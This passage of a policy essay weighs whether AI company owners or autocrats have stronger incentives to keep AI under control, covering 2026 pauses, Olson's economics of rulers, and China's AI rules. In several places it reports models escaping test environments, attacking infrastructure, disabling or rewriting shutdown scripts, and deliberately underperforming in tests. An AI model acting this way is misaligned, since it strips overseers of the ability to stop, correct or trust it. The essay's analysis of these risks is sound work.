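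Differences in preferences have the same effect. Even if all ten people agreed on the risk, those who cared most about the benefits or least about dying would be the most likely to build.

Amodei does not fit this pattern neatly, because his estimates of the risk are high. He argues that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry, so he could think AI very dangerous and still want to build it. Selection may then favour people who overrate their carefulness. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that AI development almost certainly could not be stopped and that someone other than Google should build AI first, and they founded OpenAI that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk created xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. Each company began partly out of distrust of the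 existing ones, and each became another competitor for market share.

### Promises to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. The company kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

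The old promise had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version also allowed this if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

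Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rule also gave the company a reason to conclude that its models were still below the threshold. But they worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other developers would drop such promises too without adopting the new reports.

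The change is what one would expect in a race between AI companies. The founders' fear of human extinction did not free Anthropic from competitive pressure, though a company that cared only about profit might never have made the promise.

Other developers have also weakened or missed commitments. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, then disbanded the team within a year. In April 2025 it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. xAI missed its own deadline for a final safety framework in May 2025, and released Grok 4 two months later without a safety report. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it would stop developing a system whose risks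 were critical and could not be reduced.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI paused first, stopping one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release. It did so after its models broke into Hugging Face and early evidence emerged that an unreleased model called Astra could be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of this training remained on hold. New monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use. OpenAI's own policy had committed it to pausing at that level of danger (Fortune, 2026), so on this occasion the company kept its commitment.

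When OpenAI paused, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in which its models acted without authorisation. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. No other leading developer had revealed a similar pause by then, though employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing the whole industry. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it.

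On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although no incident had forced it to. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

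In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or slightly more. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Using the same model, Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

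These estimates come from a speculative model, and they measure only the delay. Six weeks of better security could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the pause. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gives up by pausing. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would use its computers for the next stage as usual. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

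### Criticism from employees and outsiders

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It was much less impressed by the safeguards, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. The founders' concern had made the company unusually open, but there was not yet strong evidence that it could control its models.

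Some employees had lost confidence by then. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but he stayed at the company and judged current models to be low-risk.

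On October 8 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers. Employees who resign can warn the public and make recruitment harder. They also leave decisions to the people who worry least about safety, so the selection of less worried people continues long after a company's founding.

The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 warning that Amodei signed, publicly criticised his company, Anthropic, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI, using its reputation for safety to win over investors and quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the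 Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development.

The signatories want very different things, and some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a token salary. The complaint about weaker pledges is still fair, except for the word "quietly", because Anthropic announced the February change itself. In his essay twelve days later, Amodei admitted to many mistakes but said Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

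### Whether stopping alone would help

Amodei's main defence is that if Anthropic stopped, less careful companies or authoritarian states would take the lead. He also thinks a leading company can start a "race to the top". He says that when new recruits turn down other companies and tell them they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He accepts that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

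Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with numbers. If Anthropic would have an 80 per cent chance of developing AI safely and its rivals only 60 per cent, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The argument holds if those numbers are right and stopping would not change what others do.

Stopping might, however, persuade governments or rivals to slow down too. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90 per cent. On the commenter's figures, Anthropic should then stop only if the probability that this would cause such a slowdown is more than two-thirds. If Anthropic's chance of success is 70 per cent and its rivals' is 65 per cent, a probability above one in five is enough. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, which its leaders are badly placed to judge.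 The leaders of every developer could make the same argument, and most of them would have to be wrong.

China makes the choice harder. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and concludes that they should slow down without stopping. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Both accept that one company's restraint cannot solve the problem. But a company has many options between stopping for good and racing at full speed, and the defence does not justify refusing a delay that would reduce its lead only slightly.

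### What a profit-seeking company would have done

The best evidence of founders' concern comes from acts that cost money and bring the company little in return. There were also good commercial reasons for many of the acts above.

| Act | Commercial reason | Would a company that cared only about profit have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' pauses after their models attacked outsiders | Avoiding lawsuits, new laws and the loss of frightened customers | Probably |
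| OpenAI's additional monitoring | The same, though at a high running cost | Some of it |
| Anthropic dropping its promise to pause | Keeping up with rivals | Yes |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Protecting its most valuable asset from theft | The security work, probably; a delay for better alignment, perhaps not |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Goodwill among regulators and recruits | Probably not |
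| Anthropic giving outside evaluators access like an employee's | The same, with a risk of embarrassing findings | Probably not |

Goodwill can be very valuable to a company whose researchers could easily work elsewhere. Amodei's account of recruitment implies that responsible practices help Anthropic to hire, so even the last two acts might earn the company as much as they cost it. Amodei also wants federal law to leave AI companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Anthropic could lose money under such a law, but rivals that take less care would lose more.

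Anthropic's refusal to give the Department of War unrestricted use of its models was a riskier commercial decision than any of these. The refusal is good evidence that the founders will sometimes give up business for a principle. But the dispute was about how a customer would use a system that worked as intended, so it is weaker evidence of how much they would spend to keep control of one that didn't. The 14-day wait is more direct evidence of that, though Amodei describes it as an experiment, and the company is free to end it.

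## What rulers stand to lose

A founder who decides that a company has become too dangerous can sell shares, resign and stay rich. Autocrats, meaning rulers whom no court or parliament can overrule, cannot sell their position or spread their risk across many countries as investors do across companies. They also cannot start again after failing, as a bankrupt founder can, because whoever replaces them has good reason to stop them from returning to power. Founders might die in the largest AI disasters, but a ruler could lose freedom or life in a failure that did little other damage. This suggests that autocrats have a stronger reason than company owners to keep control of the AI systems they depend on.

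Elon Musk says he warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligent AI could usurp the Communist Party's power. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2023 that he had given the warning during a visit about six weeks earlier. He thought it had resonated because, as Tangermann quotes him in *Wake Up Sheeple*, "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". This is only Musk's impression of how the officials reacted.

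### A share of every loss

The economic part of the argument comes from Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). The paper begins with China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, who robbed people and moved on. Olson argued that a bandit who settles down and taxes the same people every year gains when they produce more. Such a ruler therefore leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, stops others from robbing or killing them, and pays for public order.

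Olson called this an encompassing interest. Its strength depends on t, the share of national income that the ruler takes. A ruler who takes a third of any extra income pays the whole cost of a public good and receives a third of the benefit, so the ruler gains by spending more until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income. The ruler also bears a third of any damage to the economy, and so will pay a dollar to prevent more than three dollars of damage. In the original example of a $1 trillion developer and a $10 trillion disaster, the owners would pay a dollar only to prevent at least ten dollars of damage.

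Olson still thought democracy worked better. Members of a democratic majority can tax everyone else for their own benefit, but they also earn their living in the economy they tax. If they earn three-fifths of national income and transfer another fifth to themselves, they bear four-fifths of any damage, more than twice the autocrat's share. But elections do not always put such a broad group in charge. Olson estimated that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until its demands cost society at least a hundred times what it gains. A democracy that let AI developers write its safety rules could therefore do worse than a selfish autocrat.

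### When a ruler would buy the precaution

In the original example, the developer's owners declined the $10 billion precaution because halving the 1 per cent chance of disaster was worth only $5 billion to them. For a ruler, let D be the damage to the ruler's own country, and R the value in dollars that the ruler places on staying in power, including freedom and life. If the disaster would also bring the ruler down, the ruler buys the precaution when

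0.5% × (t × D + R) > $10 billion

The ruler therefore takes the precaution only if tD + R is more than $2 trillion. If it is between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, the ruler values the precaution more than the company's owners do but still declines it.

R can be very large because rulers can spend the state's money to protect themselves. A ruler who collects $5 trillion a year in taxes and would give up 30 per cent of one year's revenue to avoid certain overthrow has an R of $1.5 trillion.

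| Ruler | t | D | R | Value of the precaution to the ruler | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-third | $10 trillion | Nothing | $16.7 billion | Yes |
| B | 10% | $10 trillion | Nothing | $5 billion | No |
| C | 10% | $10 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $12.5 billion | Yes |
| D | One-third | $2 trillion | Nothing | $3.3 billion | No |
| E | One-third | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $10.8 billion | Yes |
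| F | 1% | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $3 billion | No |

Ruler A buys the precaution even with no fear of losing power, and ruler B is exactly as careful as the company. Rulers D and F are less careful than the company, D because it ignores the four-fifths of the damage that falls on other countries, and F because it has a small share of the economy. Ruler F's case may be the more realistic one. Many modern governments collect a quarter or more of national income, but most of it goes on pensions, schools and soldiers' pay, and a ruler who cut those to pay for palaces or weapons might soon lose power.

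Rulers can also make others pay most of the cost by ordering an AI company to buy the precaution. If the $10 billion comes out of the national income that the ruler taxes, the ruler bears only a fraction t of it, which is $3.3 billion for rulers A, D and E, $1 billion for B and C, and $100 million for F. All of them gain from giving the order except D, who breaks even. This is an advantage over a company that has to pay for its own safety measures, although a democratic government can give the same order.

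The calculation changes if the precaution takes time as well as money. A ruler may be counting on an AI system to defend the country against a rival or to uncover plots at home. If several months of extra testing made losing power half a percentage point more likely, R would drop out of the formula, as the share price did in the race between companies. Only the ruler's share of the economic damage would remain. For ruler C, that share is worth $5 billion, too little to justify spending $10 billion from the treasury.

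Olson's argument also applies only to rulers who expect to stay. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than a year's taxes on it, and by printing money regardless of what happens to prices later. Suppose the disaster would come ten years from now, and ruler A has an even chance of still being in power then. The precaution is worth about $8.3 billion to A, so A declines it. Olson thought a ruler with a likely heir would take a longer view, so subjects had a selfish reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Many dictators have no agreed successor, partly because anyone strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one.

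### What happened to rulers who lost power

The claim that autocrats have more to lose personally rests on historical records. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) used the Archigos dataset to study 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He separated regular exits, such as election defeats, term limits and retirement, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and assassinations. He also recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office.

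Of the leaders who left office in a regular way, 92 per cent suffered no punishment. Of those who left irregularly, only 20 per cent went unpunished, while 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison or house arrest, and 18 per cent lost their lives.

When autocrats lose office, they are much more likely than democratic leaders to lose it irregularly. Goemans estimated that an autocrat who had come to power by regular means and stayed at peace had about a 14 per cent chance of an irregular exit within five years, compared with 5 per cent for the leader of a parliamentary democracy. The democratic leader also had roughly a 90 per cent chance of a regular exit in that time, while the autocrat had almost none. If each type of exit carried the same risk of punishment in both kinds of country, about 12 per cent of the democratic leaders who lost office would have suffered exile, prison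 or death, compared with nearly 80 per cent of the autocrats. The real gap may be wider, because the regular exits include retirements from undemocratic governments, which are probably less safe.

Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) gives lower figures for more recent years, probably because it also counts peaceful departures. Among rulers outside the West who left power after 1989, 6.5 per cent went to prison and 2 per cent died. The risks were greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where 23 per cent went into exile, about 8 per cent went to prison and 5 per cent died. Bill and Hillary Clinton, by contrast, earned $140 million from speeches between 2007 and 2015.

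Exile was the most common punishment in Goemans's data, and it was sometimes comfortable. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls it a traditional "golden parachute" for unpopular leaders. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Marcos also had hundreds of millions of dollars in Swiss banks, so some rulers do diversify their wealth.

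Exile has become a less reliable way out for rulers. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003, but an international court later tried him for war crimes and sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya turned down several offers of sanctuary in 2011 and kept fighting until he was killed, and Krcmaric notes that some commentators blamed the threat of international prosecution. Exile would also be much less useful to a ruler fleeing an AI disaster that was spreading across borders.

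None of these leaders fell because they lost control of an AI system. The records are good evidence of what rulers lose when they are overthrown, but not of how likely an AI failure would be to get a ruler overthrown.

### Overthrow as a kind of bankruptcy

A ruler's personal loss has a limit too, because death is the worst penalty anyone can impose. A ruler who expects to die in a coup after a $1 trillion disaster has nothing more to fear personally from a $10 trillion one.

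The formula above adds tD to R, which hides part of this problem. A fallen ruler no longer collects taxes, and so has no selfish reason to care how much the economy has shrunk. If a disaster is certain to remove the ruler from power, the ruler's whole loss is R, which already includes the office's future revenue. The precaution is then worth $7.5 billion to rulers C and E, who would decline it, although they still value it more than the company's owners do.

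Overthrow therefore affects a ruler's incentives much as bankruptcy affects an owner's. If a ruler would be overthrown whether a disaster did $10 trillion of harm or $5 trillion, the ruler, like the company's owners, has no selfish reason to build a shutdown system that would halve the harm. The system benefits the ruler only if it reduces the harm enough for the ruler to stay in power.

### Gambling for survival

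Harsh punishment can also make rulers reckless. Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994) examines leaders who know more than their citizens about a foreign intervention. Leaders who expect to lose office if the fighting stops may keep fighting, because only an unlikely victory would keep them in office, while other people suffer the extra casualties.

A threatened ruler could gamble with AI in the same way. Suppose a ruler has a 60 per cent chance of losing power in a coup this year. An untested AI surveillance system would cut that to 30 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the ruler's officials would lose control of it, causing the government to collapse. The total chance of losing power falls to 37 per cent, so the ruler switches the system on. This ruler would accept up to about a 43 per cent chance of losing control of it. Now suppose a secure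 ruler has a 2 per cent chance of losing power in a coup, and the same system would halve it. That ruler would accept only about a 1 per cent chance of losing control.

The evidence from wars supports this only in part. Goemans rejects Downs and Rocke's assumption that defeat cannot make a leader worse off, because he found that losing a war sharply raises the risk of an irregular exit. Without a war, a leader who had seized power by irregular means in a country that was neither a full democracy nor a full autocracy had about a 25 per cent chance of an irregular exit within three years. If the leader started a war and lost it, the chance rose to 54 per cent.

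Smaller confrontations look like much better gambles. For a leader who had seized power in a country changing from one political system to another, the risk over three years was 27 per cent at peace, 12 per cent after starting and winning an international crisis, 14 per cent after a draw and about 30 per cent after a defeat. A leader who already feared a coup had little to lose by starting a crisis, although the estimated benefit of winning is statistically weak.

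Amin took this gamble in 1978, when Uganda's economy was failing and he was purging his inner circle. After his deputy was hurt in a suspicious car crash, the deputy's supporters in the army revolted, and some fled to Tanzania. Amin sent troops across the border after them. According to Goemans, people at the time agreed that his main aim was to deal with the threat from his own army. Tanzanian forces and Ugandan dissidents took Kampala the following year. Amin's soldiers and subjects suffered most of the harm from the gamble, since he ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia.

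The most firmly established dictators may not be the most likely to gamble. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) argues that democracies and full autocracies both tend to withdraw from wars they are losing, democracies to satisfy the public and autocrats to avoid being overthrown by enemies at home. The governments that fight on are mixed ones, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say. His examples are Germany and Russia in the First World War, whose leaders kept fighting after they had realised they were losing. The German emperor died in exile in the Netherlands, and the Bolsheviks shot the tsar.

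A safer retirement could make rulers more willing to accept a small loss. In Debs and Goemans's model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, leaders offer more concessions to avoid a war when losing office is less dangerous for them. The same reasoning applies to a ruler deciding whether to switch off an AI system that the security services rely on. If switching it off might lead to a coup and the ruler's execution, the ruler will probably leave it running and hope that the warning signs are a false alarm.

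### The famine that Mao survived

A national disaster may not bring the ruler down, though the calculations so far have mostly assumed that it would. Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, forcing Chinese farmers into communes and sending millions of people to make steel. Local officials reported hugely inflated harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. Historians' estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. China's official figures show that the economy shrank by more than a quarter in 1961.

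Mao remained chairman of the Communist Party. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Mao let colleagues repair the economy after the famine, but in 1966 he turned on them in the Cultural Revolution. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody in 1969. Mao died in office in 1976, aged 82.

Olson explains why suffering on this scale need not cause a revolt. A person who joins an uprising risks everything but gets only a tiny share of the benefit if it succeeds, so each person has a reason to let others take the risk. He concludes that determined autocrats, from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein, can survive even when they impose terrible suffering on their people.

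If one disaster in ten would topple the ruler, the formula should include only about a tenth of R, which is $150 billion for ruler C. The precaution is then worth less than $6 billion to C, barely more than it is worth to the company's owners.

The ruler still bears a share of the economic damage, but that share leaves out most of the harm of a death. Suppose a worker would have earned $10,000 a year for another 30 years. A ruler who takes a third of that income loses $100,000 when the worker dies, a tenth of the $1 million value of a life used in the earlier extinction example. When a pensioner dies, the ruler may save money. Most of the harm from such a disaster is therefore an externality for the ruler, as it is for a company.

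AI could widen this gap. Olson's bandit protects people because they produce the income he taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, a disaster could kill a large part of the population while barely reducing a ruler's revenue, provided the data centres and power stations kept running.

The famine also shows that an incentive is little use to a ruler who receives false information. Mao stood to lose a lot of tax revenue, but officials who feared him had good reason to hide the shortage. Engineers who feared a ruler might likewise hide an AI system's failures.

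### Obedience to the ruler and public safety

What a ruler needs most is an AI system that obeys the ruler. Many of the same precautions also protect the public, since a system that nobody can stop is dangerous to both. But the two interests can differ enormously in size. Suppose a ruler has a t of one-third and an R of $1.5 trillion, and can halve the 1 per cent chance of either of these failures:

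| Failure | Damage to the country | Does the ruler fall? | Value of halving the risk to the country | Value of halving the risk to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The palace guard's AI system turns against the ruler | $10 billion | Yes | $50 million | About $7.5 billion |
| An AI system wrecks a distant province's industry | $1 trillion | No | $5 billion | About $1.7 billion |

The ruler would spend more than four times as much to prevent the palace failure as to prevent the industrial disaster, even though the industrial disaster does a hundred times as much damage. A country could therefore have excellent control over the systems that guard its leaders and poor control over those that run its chemical plants.

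Some safety measures would protect the public but weaken rulers. An AI system that refused to help fire on a crowd would make massacres less likely, but a ruler might regard the refusal as a dangerous fault. Human soldiers have sometimes refused such orders, and a ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would be harder to overthrow.

Controllability also depends on who controls the system. A system that always obeys the defence ministry is under control in the ordinary sense, but could help the defence minister seize power. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore insist that nobody else can give the system orders or shut it down. If the system then failed while the ruler was asleep or ill, the engineers watching it might have no authority to stop it. By most accounts, Stalin's guards waited most of a day in March 1953 before they dared enter the room where he lay helpless after a stroke.

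## How autocratic governments have handled control of AI

China is the only autocracy with frontier developers, so its record is the best available test of whether autocratic rulers are as careful about AI as their personal stakes suggest. Xi Jinping has spoken increasingly directly about loss of control, and his officials have described the danger in detail. But the AI rules that China enforces are mainly about content, and none of the main binding rules requires developers to prove that they can stop their own systems.

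### What Xi Jinping has said

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so top officials, that China must "win superiority" in AI and also ensure that it is safe, reliable and controllable, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He went further in a public speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the speech, that this was his first known mention of loss of control over AI specifically.

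Arcesati also warns that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. Xi used it in the last sense in April 2025, when he asked for "autonomously controllable" AI chips and software. He could want all of these without ever worrying about a model that resists being shut down. After he discussed the internet with the Politburo in November 2025, the Georgetown University centre that translated Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025) concluded that he seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online.

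In November 2024, Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Xi's agreement is consistent with an autocrat's fear of losing control, but it is weak evidence of that fear because Biden, an elected president about to leave office, agreed to the same thing.

### The safety frameworks

The most detailed official account of the danger of losing control of AI is China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 has published a version every September since 2024, guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the first version said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added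 that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the 2025 version also recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes real incidents in which models disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately did worse in tests, and broke out of test environments into live systems. It warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. But it also calls innovation the first priority and lists foreign restrictions on chips and software among the safety risks.

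The frameworks are not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. By October 2025, China had already done so for some of the first framework's recommendations, with standards on labelling AI-generated content. Standards on loss of control may take longer. A state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

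### Rules about content and rules about control

| Measure | Main subject | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Political content, discrimination, privacy and accuracy | Binding |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Marking AI-generated content | Binding |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | A general promise to support AI and monitor its risks | Binding, but sets no safety test for developers |
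| AI companion rules, 2026 | Emotional dependence and the protection of children | Binding |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Security of AI agents, including loss of control | Guidance |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024–2026 | Nearly every AI risk, including loss of control | Voluntary |

Under China's 2023 rules, a company must register an AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators' 2024 testing standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that threatens the state or the socialist system. A service must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions, and refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Loss of control is not one of the 31 risks, although regulators do tell companies in the standard to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself.

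The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company has not offered to the Chinese public. The rules would not have covered a model's escape from a closed test environment, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, even though a developer may be most likely to lose control of a powerful new model while still testing it.

Chinese regulators enforce the content rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that they penalised ByteDance's apps Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking the labelling rules. They don't appear to have punished any developer for losing control of a model, and they have few binding rules that would let them do so.

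The agent guidelines, issued in May 2026, come closest to such a rule. The Straits Times reports that they call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final decision. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports, describes plans for standards meant partly to stop AI from escaping human control, but gives no timetable.

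Democratic governments acted sooner than China's, which is evidence against the view that personal danger makes autocrats the strictest regulators of AI. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its accompanying code of practice counts loss of control as one of them. California requires large developers to report some losses of control. A law professor at the University of Hong Kong argued that China was deliberately lenient to help its AI companies grow, and that regulation might fall so far behind that accidents or even disasters would follow (Zhang 2024).

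### Chinese developers' safety testing

Chinese companies have published less about safety than American ones. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only one of the five from companies incorporated in China had a safety framework, compared with half of all 30. The others may have had unpublished procedures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that Chinese developers acknowledged the value of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically.

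The international standard is low, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai a D. Meta and xAI also got a D, so grades varied as much among American companies as between the two countries.

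DeepSeek published a risk policy on December 3, 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of a riskier model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. The European code of practice lists almost the same four risks, so European regulation may have influenced the policy as much as Xi's speeches did.

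A new DeepSeek model needs only the ordinary safety tests in any area where it is less capable than the strongest model already available to download. This is reasonable when the new model adds little to the danger. But each time any company releases a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release one nearly as dangerous without its committee's approval. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

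About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests. With DeepSeek's safeguards switched on, it did so in 12 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those safeguards run on the company's servers, so people who download a model do not get them.

Other Chinese developers have had similar problems. In August 2026 Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax said it had strengthened its defences after its M4 model found ways to escape a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. MiniMax also left some capabilities out of the public version.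 Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper that uses these measures to defend Chinese AI against foreign criticism, but MiniMax had little to gain by inventing the incident.

Concordia AI, which also tracks the risks of leading models from several countries, reported in its May 2026 *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is surprising if companies have a stronger selfish reason to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. The most likely explanation is that a filter that blocks dangerous requests is easier to build than a model that reliably accepts being shut down.

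### Who would pay in China

Most Chinese developers are private or listed companies whose shareholders have limited liability, like American ones. Alibaba and Tencent have been listed for years, and Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is still private, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it. If one of these companies caused a disaster, its owners could lose their investment, but they would not share Xi's risk of losing office.

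Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, people harmed by AI software can recover damages only if the provider was at fault. The official commentary says that developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, which could help the victims of an escaped model.

Chinese executives can lose far more than their shares. In 2008, milk powder contaminated with melamine, an industrial chemical, killed six babies and made about 300,000 ill. The best-known producer, Sanlu, went bankrupt, its chairwoman received a life sentence, and the state executed two men who had supplied the chemical or the tainted milk. A Chinese AI founder who remembers this may fear an accident more than an American founder would.

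But such punishments also give people a reason to hide problems, as officials did during Mao's famine. Sanlu had received complaints for months before it told the city government in early August 2008, and city officials then waited more than a month to tell the province. Beijing was hosting the Olympics at the time. An AI company might hide an escaped model in the same way.

### Harari's argument about dictators

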